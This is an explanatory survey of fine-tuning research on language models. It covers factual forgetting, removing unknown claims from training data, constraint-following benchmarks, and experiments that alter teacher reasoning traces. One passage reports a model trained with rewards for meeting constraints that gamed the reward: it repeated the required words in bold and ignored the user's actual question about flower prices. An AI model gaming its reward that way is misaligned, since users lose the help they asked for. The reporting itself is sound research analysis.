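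Researchers have concluded that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. In an experiment cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), after a model had learned new facts, the words that answered questions about those facts became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

The random identifiers are strong evidence against a general habit of making up answers. A model could still learn to make up answers only when a question contains a strange code, but interference seems to be the better explanation for the loss of facts that the model used to know. These tests can't show whether fine-tuning makes a model more willing to answer questions whose answers it never knew, because they only measure correct answers to questions the model once got right.

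Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the damage by adding a term to the loss that penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the fall from 15 points to about two, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

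The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen 2.5 scored 7.4 points below its peak on a test of known facts, but 2.6 points below its starting score. With the extra loss term, it finished 3.1 points above its starting score.

### Removing claims the model can't recall

Instruction responses are usually longer than a short answer such as "Hubbard County" and can mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried to remove the unknown claims from 3,468 English examples in OpenAssistant. GPT-5-mini split each response into separate claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.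 About 79% of the factual claims met this test, and GPT-5-mini rewrote the responses without the rest.

The table shows what the fine-tuned models wrote when Becker and colleagues asked them for biographies of 500 people. It includes an older method that removes claims the base model gives a low probability. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
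|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | About 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Without low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | About 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Without claims the model couldn't recall | 252 | 2,561 | About 2,000 | 56.2% |

The new method removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones, mainly because the model refused to write half of the biographies. If too little of a training response remained, GPT-5-mini could turn it into a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse directly from those examples. The middle row is better evidence that unknown claims in the training data cause false ones in the output. That model made about a third fewer unsupported claims without refusing more often or losing many supported ones.

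Fine-tuning can still teach facts. After training Llama 3 8B on multi-fact questions, Raghavendra and colleagues also trained it on their 100 news events. Its accuracy on questions that required combining an event with other knowledge rose from 27% to 55%. Putting the event in the prompt worked better, at 71%. The researchers didn't check whether training on the events had made the model lose other facts.

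### Following exact constraints

A request can also include a constraint that a program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that must appear. The usual test, IFEval, has 25 kinds of constraint, and by 2025 some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned those 25 kinds rather than the general skill of following constraints. They built IFBench, which attaches 58 new constraints to 300 requests from real users. For example, one constraint requires a response to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50% on IFBench.

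The low scores don't prove that models had overfitted to IFEval, because Pyatkin and colleagues also chose the new constraints to be hard. Their training experiments are more informative. They wrote another 29 constraints for training, added IFEval's 25, and attached several at a time to prompts from the Tülu 3 dataset. They then trained the model with RLVR, rewarding it for each constraint it met.

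The table follows the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of its responses.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on instruction data | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Then preference tuning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, with an added reward for general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

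Training with RLVR on constraints raised the IFBench score by 19 points, although none of the IFBench constraints were in the training data. So the skill transferred to new constraints, but unevenly. The score on constraints about particular words rose from 7.0 to 48.1, while the score on counting constraints rose only from 45.3 to 53.1.

Training with several constraints per request worked better than training with one. Models did worse when the numbers in the training constraints didn't overlap with those in the test, for example when they were trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits below 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range itself.

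A model that gets better at following familiar constraints may improve much less on new ones. In one comparison on the same prompts, RLVR beat preference tuning by ten points on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, but by only 1.3 on IFBench, which tests new ones. Transfer was better when training started from a base model and had it reason before answering. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 53.7 on IFBench, compared with 45.9 when training started from a version that was already an assistant.

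The reward also taught the model to neglect the request itself. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and added that the response must include certain words and highlight at least six passages. The trained model only repeated the required words in bold and never mentioned flowers or prices. Across the benchmarks, GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's responses lower than the earlier model's when it judged them without the constraints.

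Adding a reward for general quality recovered most of the lost AlpacaEval score, but the IFBench score fell to 30, less than five points above its level before training on constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues report this result after 1,100 steps, while their runs typically took about 2,000, so longer training might recover some of the difference.

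## Experiments on what models copy from reasoning traces

A teacher model's reasoning traces contain its arithmetic, verbal habits, order of steps, wrong turns and final answers. Any of these could explain why a student model trained on the traces scores higher, so researchers have altered them one at a time.

### Numbers, words and the order of steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,618 maths traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of the Qwen team's reasoning model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the original traces and then on altered copies.

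One of their sample problems asks for how many integers n the expression √((log n² − (log n)²)/(log n − 3)) is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The long trace they print for it comes down to this:

1. Let x = log n. The fraction under the root becomes x(2 − x)/(x − 3), and it mustn't be negative.
2. Its sign can change only at x = 0, 2 and 3, where n is 1, 100 and 1,000.
3. Between 1 and 100, try n = 10. The fraction is −1/2, so these values fail.
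4. Between 100 and 1,000, try n = 300. The fraction is about 2.26, so these values work.
5. Above 1,000, try n = 10,000. The fraction is −8, so these values fail.
6. At n = 1 and n = 100 the fraction is zero, which is fine. At n = 1,000 it is undefined. That leaves 1 and everything from 100 to 999, or 901 values.
7. Wait, did I count 100 twice? No, it's only in the second group. The answer is 901.

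Replacing digits at random might turn step 3 into "try n = 47. The fraction is −6/2". Removing sentences with reasoning keywords would cut part of step 7, which opens with "Wait". Shuffling could move step 7 to the top, so that the trace starts by checking a count that hasn't been made yet. Deleting steps 2 and 4 would remove the support for the range from 100 to 999. For insertions, the team replaced steps with ones from other correct traces, so step 4 might become sound reasoning about seating guests at a table. In each case, they left the written solution that follows the trace unchanged.

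The table gives average scores on four maths tests: MATH, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier competition) and OlympiadBench.

| Training traces | Average score (share altered) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Random digits | 64.5 (20%), 64.2 (50%), 62.0 (70%), 2.7 (100%) |
| Keywords removed | 62.3 (20%), 65.9 (50%), 63.0 (100%) |
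| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%), 57.2 (67%), 56.1 (100%) |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%), 53.5 (67%), 49.5 (100%) |
| Steps from other traces inserted | 63.7 (33%), 52.0 (67%), 44.5 (100%) |

The paper gives the starting model's average as 56.7, but the four scores it lists average 54.2. Measured against the correct average, even training on fully shuffled traces improved the model slightly.

Small gaps in this table mean little, since a single AIME problem moves the four-test average by 0.8 points and the keyword scores vary without a pattern. Changing the steps lowers scores much more, and the drop grows with the share of steps changed.

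The shuffled traces are the best evidence that a model needs more than the language of reasoning to solve problems well. On AIME, the model trained on fully shuffled traces wrote about 18,000 tokens per response and used 210 reasoning keywords, compared with 13,000 tokens and 143 keywords for the model trained on intact traces. Yet it solved only seven problems, while the other model solved 12. After training on shuffled traces, more than 92% of responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

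Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The claim about content is too strong. If a program replaces 70% of digits at random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left untouched, plus a tenth of the other 70%), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The correct digit is still the best guess at every position. When every digit is replaced, all ten are equally common, so no guess is better than another, and the score drops to 2.7. The student, which had learned arithmetic long before this experiment, can tolerate a lot of random noise, but that doesn't mean it ignores content.

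Deleting every step of the trace leaves a solution with no false starts, which is roughly instruction data. Training on these solutions lowered the average from 54.2 to 49.5. Training on the short solutions in NuminaMath instead gave an even lower average of 43.8. Both kinds of data also shortened the model's AIME responses, so it probably left out some of the working it used to do.

### Wrong answers and wrong steps

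Wrong final answers lowered scores by only three points, which fits what Guha and colleagues found when they filtered answers for OpenThoughts3. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared training on wrong model-written traces with training on correct human ones. Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The team sorted these by final answer, then fine-tuned small base models on the correct ones, the wrong ones, or human-written solutions. The solutions are ordinary step-by-step ones, much shorter than a reasoning model's traces.

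MBPP in the table is a set of short Python tasks. Countdown is a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target, and it comes with no human-written solutions.

| Test | Student | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong | Model solutions, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
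| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

Each figure is the best test score from the whole training run, which slightly inflates the scores in every column. Training on wrong solutions from a model still gave higher scores than training on correct solutions from people in every row that has both. Gemma-2-2B learned very little from the human solutions to MATH, since it scored 17% after training on them and its base model already scored 17% with four worked examples in the prompt.

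Chandra and colleagues think the students learn better from text that resembles their own. The loss at the start of training was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.57 on model-written ones, which supports this. They also asked Gemma-2-27B-IT to paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail, and training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised the 9B student's score on MATH from 30% to 37%. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the base model (perplexity fell from 4.00 to 3.87), and such a small change seems unlikely to account for seven points. The paraphraser may have spelled out steps that people had left implicit.

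Resemblance to the student's own text can't be the only thing that matters. The team asked the same teacher for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones. Gemma-2-2B scored 23% on MATH when trained with no flawed solutions, 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. The starting loss stayed between 0.55 and 0.59 across these mixtures, so the flawed text was about as close to the student's own as the correct text was.

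A wrong final answer is therefore a poor sign that the reasoning is bad. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with correct answers, all by the Gemma teacher. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor faults, and four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. One of the flawed solutions was to a problem in which a student has to choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of two maths courses. The teacher counted the case with both maths courses, then counted "another math course" twice more. It got three ways each time and added them up to nine, which is the correct answer.

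On Countdown, models trained on wrong solutions did much worse than models trained on correct ones, probably because one wrong operation is enough to miss the target and the model can't learn much else from the attempt.

Some evidence suggests that wrong traces can also help a model with unfamiliar problems. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tian and others, *Learning from Mistakes*, in which training on incorrect traces improved out-of-distribution scores. As with Kopiczko and colleagues' similar result, the improvement could come from harder problems rather than from the errors themselves.

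Training a model on valid reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will reason validly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested student models trained on valid traces for grade-school maths. On problems like those in training, a correct answer nearly always came with a valid trace. On problems that needed more steps, the students more often reached correct answers through traces that didn't support them. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of format and arithmetic, and failed only when the checker compared how their quantities depended on each other with the dependencies in the problem.

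The same paper found that a student model can copy signs of good reasoning from its training data. A trace with only the necessary steps looks planned, but the student may just be copying the tidy examples it was trained on. The paper notes that an invalid trace doesn't prove the model did no useful reasoning internally. But it does mean that readers who trust the traces on familiar problems shouldn't assume they can trust them on harder ones.

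### Checking and backtracking

Some habits in a trace may be worth teaching because they help a model improve more in later reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why reinforcement learning helps some models more than others. They used it to train two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game Countdown for 250 steps. Both models were poor at the game to begin with, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

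The team looked for four habits in the models' attempts. Take the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32:

- **Verification** checks a result: "(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is 32, and I've used each number once."
- **Backtracking** gives up on an approach: "30 + 3 is 33, but I can't make 1 from 25 and 4, so I'll try something else."
- **Subgoal setting** picks an intermediate target: "First I'll make a small number from 30 and 25."
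- **Backward chaining** starts from the goal: "32 is 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from the other three."

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its scores rose sharply as verification and backtracking became more common. Llama hardly used them at any point, and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team first fine-tuned the models on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to show particular habits. Every set included backtracking, alone or with other habits. After this priming, as the paper calls it, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on empty traces, or on placeholder text as long as the real traces, left Llama at 30–35%, so extra tokens alone didn't help.

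Then they primed Llama with traces that showed the right habits but always ended in a wrong answer, and it did just as well as with correct traces. This seems to conflict with the results of Chandra and colleagues, whose student models did far worse on the same game after training on wrong solutions. But Llama then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and those student models had no such stage. If a later stage can correct the answers, the earlier one only needs to teach the approach. This explanation is likely but untested, because the two experiments also used different models and traces.

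When a model had learned all four habits before reinforcement learning, the training strengthened verification and backtracking, while the other two faded. Late in training, Qwen even stopped writing out its checks and just tried one combination after another.

The preparation does not have to come from Countdown traces, which makes the evidence stronger. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result by continuing Llama's pretraining on web pages about maths, selected to contain more of these habits. Llama then matched Qwen's improvement on Countdown.

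A dataset of perfect solutions can't teach a model to recover from mistakes. Suppose every training example goes straight to the answer, as in 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32. A student model that begins with 30 + 3 has no examples of going back to try a different step. Yu and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, one by Wei and Kim and one by Wen and others, in which models trained on the shortest correct paths failed to learn to backtrack, unlike models trained with RLVR.

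Reinforcement learning taught models to backtrack without examples in those papers, but it didn't with unprimed Llama. This is probably because a reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, and a model that never abandons an approach can't be rewarded for abandoning one.

### Two teachers for the same problems

Most comparisons of teachers vary the problems and the share of correct answers along with the style of reasoning. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, controlled for the first two. They collected about 500,000 hard maths problems, had two open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated version of DeepSeek-R1) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answer them, and kept only the traces with correct answers. The two teachers perform about equally well, but the models trained on their traces did not. The table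 gives average scores on five maths tests.

| Student | DeepSeek-R1-0528 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |

Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss ones, even though the models trained on DeepSeek traces scored lower on the tests. Training for up to three times as many steps didn't close the gap in test scores, and neither did letting the models write up to 96,000 tokens.

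The loss is misleading here because it averages over every token. After training on the DeepSeek traces, Qwen3-8B had a loss below 0.1 on about three quarters of the tokens, mostly routine ones such as the digits of a simple sum. The hard tokens are those that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in the DeepSeek traces or "Thus" and "yields" in the gpt-oss ones. On a selection of these, the average losses were much closer, 1.5 and 1.8. The overall averages differ more because the DeepSeek traces have more easy text around the hard tokens. This casts some doubt on the idea that a student learns best from text close to its own, at least if closeness is measured by average loss.

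Li, Xi and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3.2, another DeepSeek model, label each step of the traces. Steps that proposed a new approach made up 33.3% of the DeepSeek traces and 22.5% of the gpt-oss traces, while steps that continued the current approach made up 62.0% and 74.6%, respectively. In the DeepSeek traces, a proposal was followed immediately by another proposal 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. The students reproduced this pattern on AIME 2024, where Qwen3-8B was more likely to move from one proposal to the next when trained on DeepSeek traces than when trained on gpt-oss traces. The DeepSeek-trained student also sometimes proposed an approach it had already found to be a dead end.

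The problem is new ideas that the teacher drops before working them out. The finding doesn't count against checking and backtracking, which by subtraction make up only about 5% of the steps in the DeepSeek traces and 3% in the gpt-oss traces. Yu and colleagues describe a study by Luo and others that makes a similar distinction, in which removing repetitive steps could improve a student, but keeping mistaken ones might help it learn to correct errors.

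If many of the DeepSeek steps are redundant, removing some shouldn't lower scores. The team deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and trained again. Scores fell clearly with the gpt-oss traces but barely changed with the DeepSeek traces, where they rose on a few tests.

The team also filtered the DeepSeek traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". The results for Qwen3-8B were:

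| Training traces | AIME 2025 | Average on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek traces | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Half with the fewest branching words | 59.1% | 59.6% |
| Half with the most branching words | 52.3% | 56.2% |
| All except the longest fifth | 46.9% | 54.5% |
| All gpt-oss traces | 58.9% | 62.7% |

Filtering out half the data raised the AIME 2025 score by 5.1 points, enough to match the gpt-oss student on that test. On the five-test average, filtering closed less than half of the gap, so the rest must come from something the filter doesn't catch.

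This is consistent with the finding that deleting branching words from traces makes little difference. A branching word marks a detour in the teacher's reasoning, and deleting the word leaves the detour in place, while dropping the whole trace removes it. However, the two halves produced by the filter contain different problems. DeepSeek-R1 may branch more on certain kinds of problem, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the problems from the effect of the branching.

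Guha and colleagues had already found that a stronger model can be a worse teacher. The two-teacher study offers one plausible reason, though nobody has tested it on the pair of teachers Guha and colleagues compared.

### How long a trace should be

Removing the longest fifth of the DeepSeek traces made student models perform worse, even though models trained on these traces explored too much. The longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, which are the ones a student model most needs in its training data. Length alone is a poor basis for choosing which traces to remove.

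Trace length isn't a good guide to which traces to keep. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which very short and very long traces both did worse than those in between, and a made-up example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a model can solve a problem in five large steps, getting each right 83% of the time, in 20 smaller steps at 98%, or in 80 tiny steps at 98.9%. Its chances of getting every step right are 39%, 67% and 41%. Smaller steps are individually safer, but beyond some point making them smaller barely reduces the risk of each step, while every added step is another chance to make a mistake. The best length is shorter for a more capable model, which handles large steps better, and longer for a harder problem, which makes large steps riskier. Both shifts match the study's results.

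Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which weak models struggled to learn from long traces, even though, by this reasoning, small models should do best with them. The suggested remedies are to mix in short solutions, take traces from a smaller teacher, or fine-tune a medium-sized model first and have it write the traces for the small one.

The conflict may come from using "length" for two different things. A trace can be longer because it splits a calculation into smaller steps, which makes it easier to follow, or because it adds alternative approaches and refers to results from thousands of tokens earlier, which makes it harder to follow. Short traces from a small teacher probably contain little exploration, and that may be why they suit a weak student, rather than their token count. The two-teacher results fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest scores of the four students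 with either teacher, and it lost 21 points when it learned from the longer, more exploratory DeepSeek traces, while the other students lost about five.

### New ability or copied form

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether fine-tuning on traces teaches a model to reason or only to write as if it were reasoning. Yu and colleagues cover both sides in their October 2026 survey but don't conclude which is right.

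As evidence that models copy form, they cite a 2025 study by Yang and others in which training on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning scores. Ten examples can't teach much mathematics, especially if they are wrong. Another study they cite concludes that SFT mostly adds knowledge about the task and may weaken reasoning.

As evidence of new ability, they cite studies that give a model many attempts at each problem. The measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it will usually fail on the first try but has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 200. Training that only makes good attempts more frequent should raise the score for one attempt but barely change the score for 200. Two of the cited studies found that SFT also increased the number of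 problems a model could solve at all. In a third, models trained on traces solved more complex problems by combining simple skills they had learned.

A related test by Li, Cao and colleagues supports the other side. A fine-tuned student's single attempt was about as good as the best of two to 16 attempts by the same model before fine-tuning, with the best chosen by a program that knew the answers. The original model's best-of-many score kept rising past 128 attempts. Fine-tuning therefore mostly made the student reliable at problems it could already solve in some attempts. Models that solved few problems even with many attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B on OlympiadBench, also gained little from the traces.

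These findings can all be true. Models differ in how much they have left to learn, and training a well-prepared Qwen model on a few thousand traces is different from training on half a million. "Form" is also too loose a word for what the experiments compare, since it can cover both writing "wait" and working each step from the ones before it. Models can do without the first, but the shuffled traces show that they solve far fewer problems without the second.

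Yu and colleagues warn that many conclusions in this field are still only correlations. Longer traces may help because of their length, but they also tend to have a different structure, come from harder problems or different teachers, and give the student more tokens to train on. The two-teacher study holds the problems and the correctness of the answers fixed but does not control for length, and DeepSeek-R1 writes longer traces than gpt-oss-120b. A cleaner test would have one teacher solve the same problems twice, once with detours and once without, and pad or trim the traces to the same number of tokens.

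## Experiments on what reasoning training costs and how mixing data changes it

Most of the gains in the previous section are on maths tests. A user may also want the answer in French or in under 100 words, and training on competition problems doesn't teach a model to follow such instructions. Several groups have measured whether reasoning models still follow them, keep their other skills, and refuse harmful requests.

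### Maths problems with a constraint attached

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that tests reasoning and instruction following together. Each of its 420 prompts combines a maths problem, from grade-school to AIME level, with one, two or three constraints that a program can check. Each of the 15 constraints limits the response's length, requires a particular language or keyword, sets a format (such as no commas or exactly three bullet points), or fixes the words at the beginning or end.

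The strict score counts a prompt only if the response meets every constraint, while a softer score is the share of constraints met. A response that meets two of three constraints gets 0% on the strict score and 67% on the softer one.

None of the 23 reasoning models did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on 50.7% of prompts. DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter model did so on 41.4%, slightly less than Qwen3-4B at 44.0%. The constraints also lowered maths accuracy. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without them and 64.3% with them, and DeepSeek's smallest distilled model fell from 52.9% to 31.7%.

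These models differ in almost everything, so Fu and colleagues also ran their own training. They generated traces for about 40,000 maths problems with QwQ-32B and kept roughly 18,000 that reached the correct answer within 8,192 tokens. They trained four Qwen2.5 models with SFT on these traces, with reinforcement learning (RL), or with both. Each cell of the table shows the strict MathIF score, followed by average accuracy on maths benchmarks.

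| Starting model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 / 1.2 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 12.5 | 9.5 / 14.6 | 11.0 / 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 / 13.6 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 10.5 / 28.4 | 14.5 / 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 / 18.9 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.3 / 24.9 | 7.6 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 / 20.7 | 8.1 / 29.1 | 8.6 / 40.7 | 7.9 / 32.6 | 7.9 / 32.7 |

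Maths accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 runs and fell in the other, SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The strict MathIF score fell in every run except RL with a format reward (a small bonus for putting the reasoning between the proper tags) on the smallest general model, where it rose slightly.

All four models followed the constraints in fewer prompts after SFT, but most of the drops were small. Three models dropped by six to nine prompts out of 420, which could easily be chance in any one run. Only Qwen2.5-7B dropped a lot, from 67 prompts to 33. All four also started with scores so low that they couldn't fall far, so the experiment is better evidence about models that have barely learned to follow constraints than about finished assistants.

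### Longer traces and forgotten constraints

Fu and colleagues suspected that a long reasoning trace puts too much text between the constraint and the answer. Models followed constraints less often when their traces were longer, but harder problems also tend to produce longer traces. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the team used budget forcing, the method from s1 that extends a trace by adding "Wait". On the same easy problems, the share of constraints met fell steadily as the team forced more extensions.

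They also continued RL on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on the length of each attempt. Attempts over the limit received no reward.

| Limit during RL | All constraints met | Share of constraints met | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 39.9% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.8% | 36.3% |
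| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |

Between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the model became worse at following instructions and no more accurate, so the paper's term "trade-off" does not fit that range.

In a test that needed no training, the team repeated the constraints at the end of the trace, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then met all the constraints on 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, although its maths score fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. So on at least a quarter of the prompts it had failed, the model could follow the constraints when they were repeated just before the answer.

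Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found a similar loss by changing only the prompt. They tested 15 models on IFEval and ComplexBench, with and without an instruction to reason step by step first. ComplexBench's instructions combine several dependent constraints. Reasoning lowered the IFEval score of all but one model and the ComplexBench score of every model. The losses varied greatly, with Llama 3 8B falling from 75.2 to 59.0 on IFEval and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 90.6 to 90.2.

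The researchers read through the responses and found that reasoning helped with constraints that need some planning, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and neglected a simple limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule. For instance, a model asked to write only in a foreign language might add an English translation.

They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. Models gave less attention to the words of the constraint while writing the answer if they had reasoned first. This fits the idea that the trace distracts the model, but some of the drop may occur simply because attention weights add up to one and the trace takes a share. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, a 20-token constraint would get 20%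 of it. Adding a 900-token trace would reduce that to 2%, even if the model could still use the constraint without difficulty.

Li, Yu and colleagues tried four remedies:

- They put examples of typical failures, with corrections, in the prompt.
- They asked the model to check its draft and revise it.
- They let the model decide whether to reason.
- They trained a separate classifier to make that decision.

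The table shows IFEval scores for five of the models.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Examples | Self-check | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
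| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | 30.9 | 25.1 | 30.1 | 36.4 | 26.2 | 30.1 |

The paper recommends the classifier, which recovered much of the loss for most models. But on IFEval, ten of the 13 models listed still scored lower with the classifier than when they answered directly, so for these short requests a developer could usually do better by not having the model reason. The self-check beat direct answers for seven of the 13, which suggests that extra text can help when the model uses it to recheck the constraints.

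### Instructions about the trace itself

A user can also give instructions about how the model should reason, such as "reason in Spanish" or "keep the reasoning under 80 words". *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open reasoning models follow such instructions, using 300 maths, science and common-sense questions. It compared how often the models followed an instruction about their reasoning trace with how often they followed the same instruction about their visible response.

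On average, the models followed the instructions in 15.6% of reasoning traces and 57.3% of responses. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, did so in 25.0% of traces and 78.7% of responses. No model wrote its trace in capital letters or as JSON when instructed to.

Even these low figures include some accidental passes. Of the 52 instructions about language, 14 required English, so a model that ignored them all and reasoned in English would pass 27% of the time, which is about what the weakest models scored. DeepSeek-R1 used the requested language every time, so at least one kind of control over the trace is possible.

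Kwon and colleagues suggest that models break instructions in their reasoning traces because of the training pipeline, since RL with verifiable rewards places little weight on the trace. Telling a model that its trace had broken the instruction and giving it a second try raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%.

They then fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on its own reasoning traces, edited to follow the instructions. A program capitalized some traces or removed their commas, and GPT-4o translated or shortened others. After training on 238 examples, the model followed the instructions in 27% of its traces, up from 11%, but its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With another 715 examples, it followed them in 44% of traces, and accuracy fell to 68%.

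The skill is fairly easy to teach, but teaching it came with a loss in accuracy. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, because the training prompts were quite different from the test questions. If they're right, the loss would be due to what the training set left out, and adding some hard maths and science problems might prevent it.

### Transfer to other skills

Researchers also disagree about transfer beyond instruction following. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared SFT and RL on an arithmetic card game and a visual navigation task. Only the models trained with RL adapted when the rules or images changed after training. The paper still found that SFT was necessary before RL to stabilise the output format. Neither task involved training on long reasoning traces, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for reasoning models.

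Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained with RL usually kept their other skills, while those trained with SFT often lost some. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of maths problems in three ways, using SFT on responses with a reasoning trace, SFT on responses without one, and RL. For both SFT versions, they collected correct responses from Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a trace. For RL, they used only the known answers.

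| Test | Base model | SFT with traces | SFT without traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four maths tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented information) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

IFEval scores fell 27 points after SFT with reasoning traces and 28 points after SFT without them, so long reasoning can't explain the loss in this experiment.

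Some of the other drops look more like answer-format problems than lost knowledge. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score far above 2.3. Most likely, the fine-tuned models rarely gave answers the scoring software could parse.

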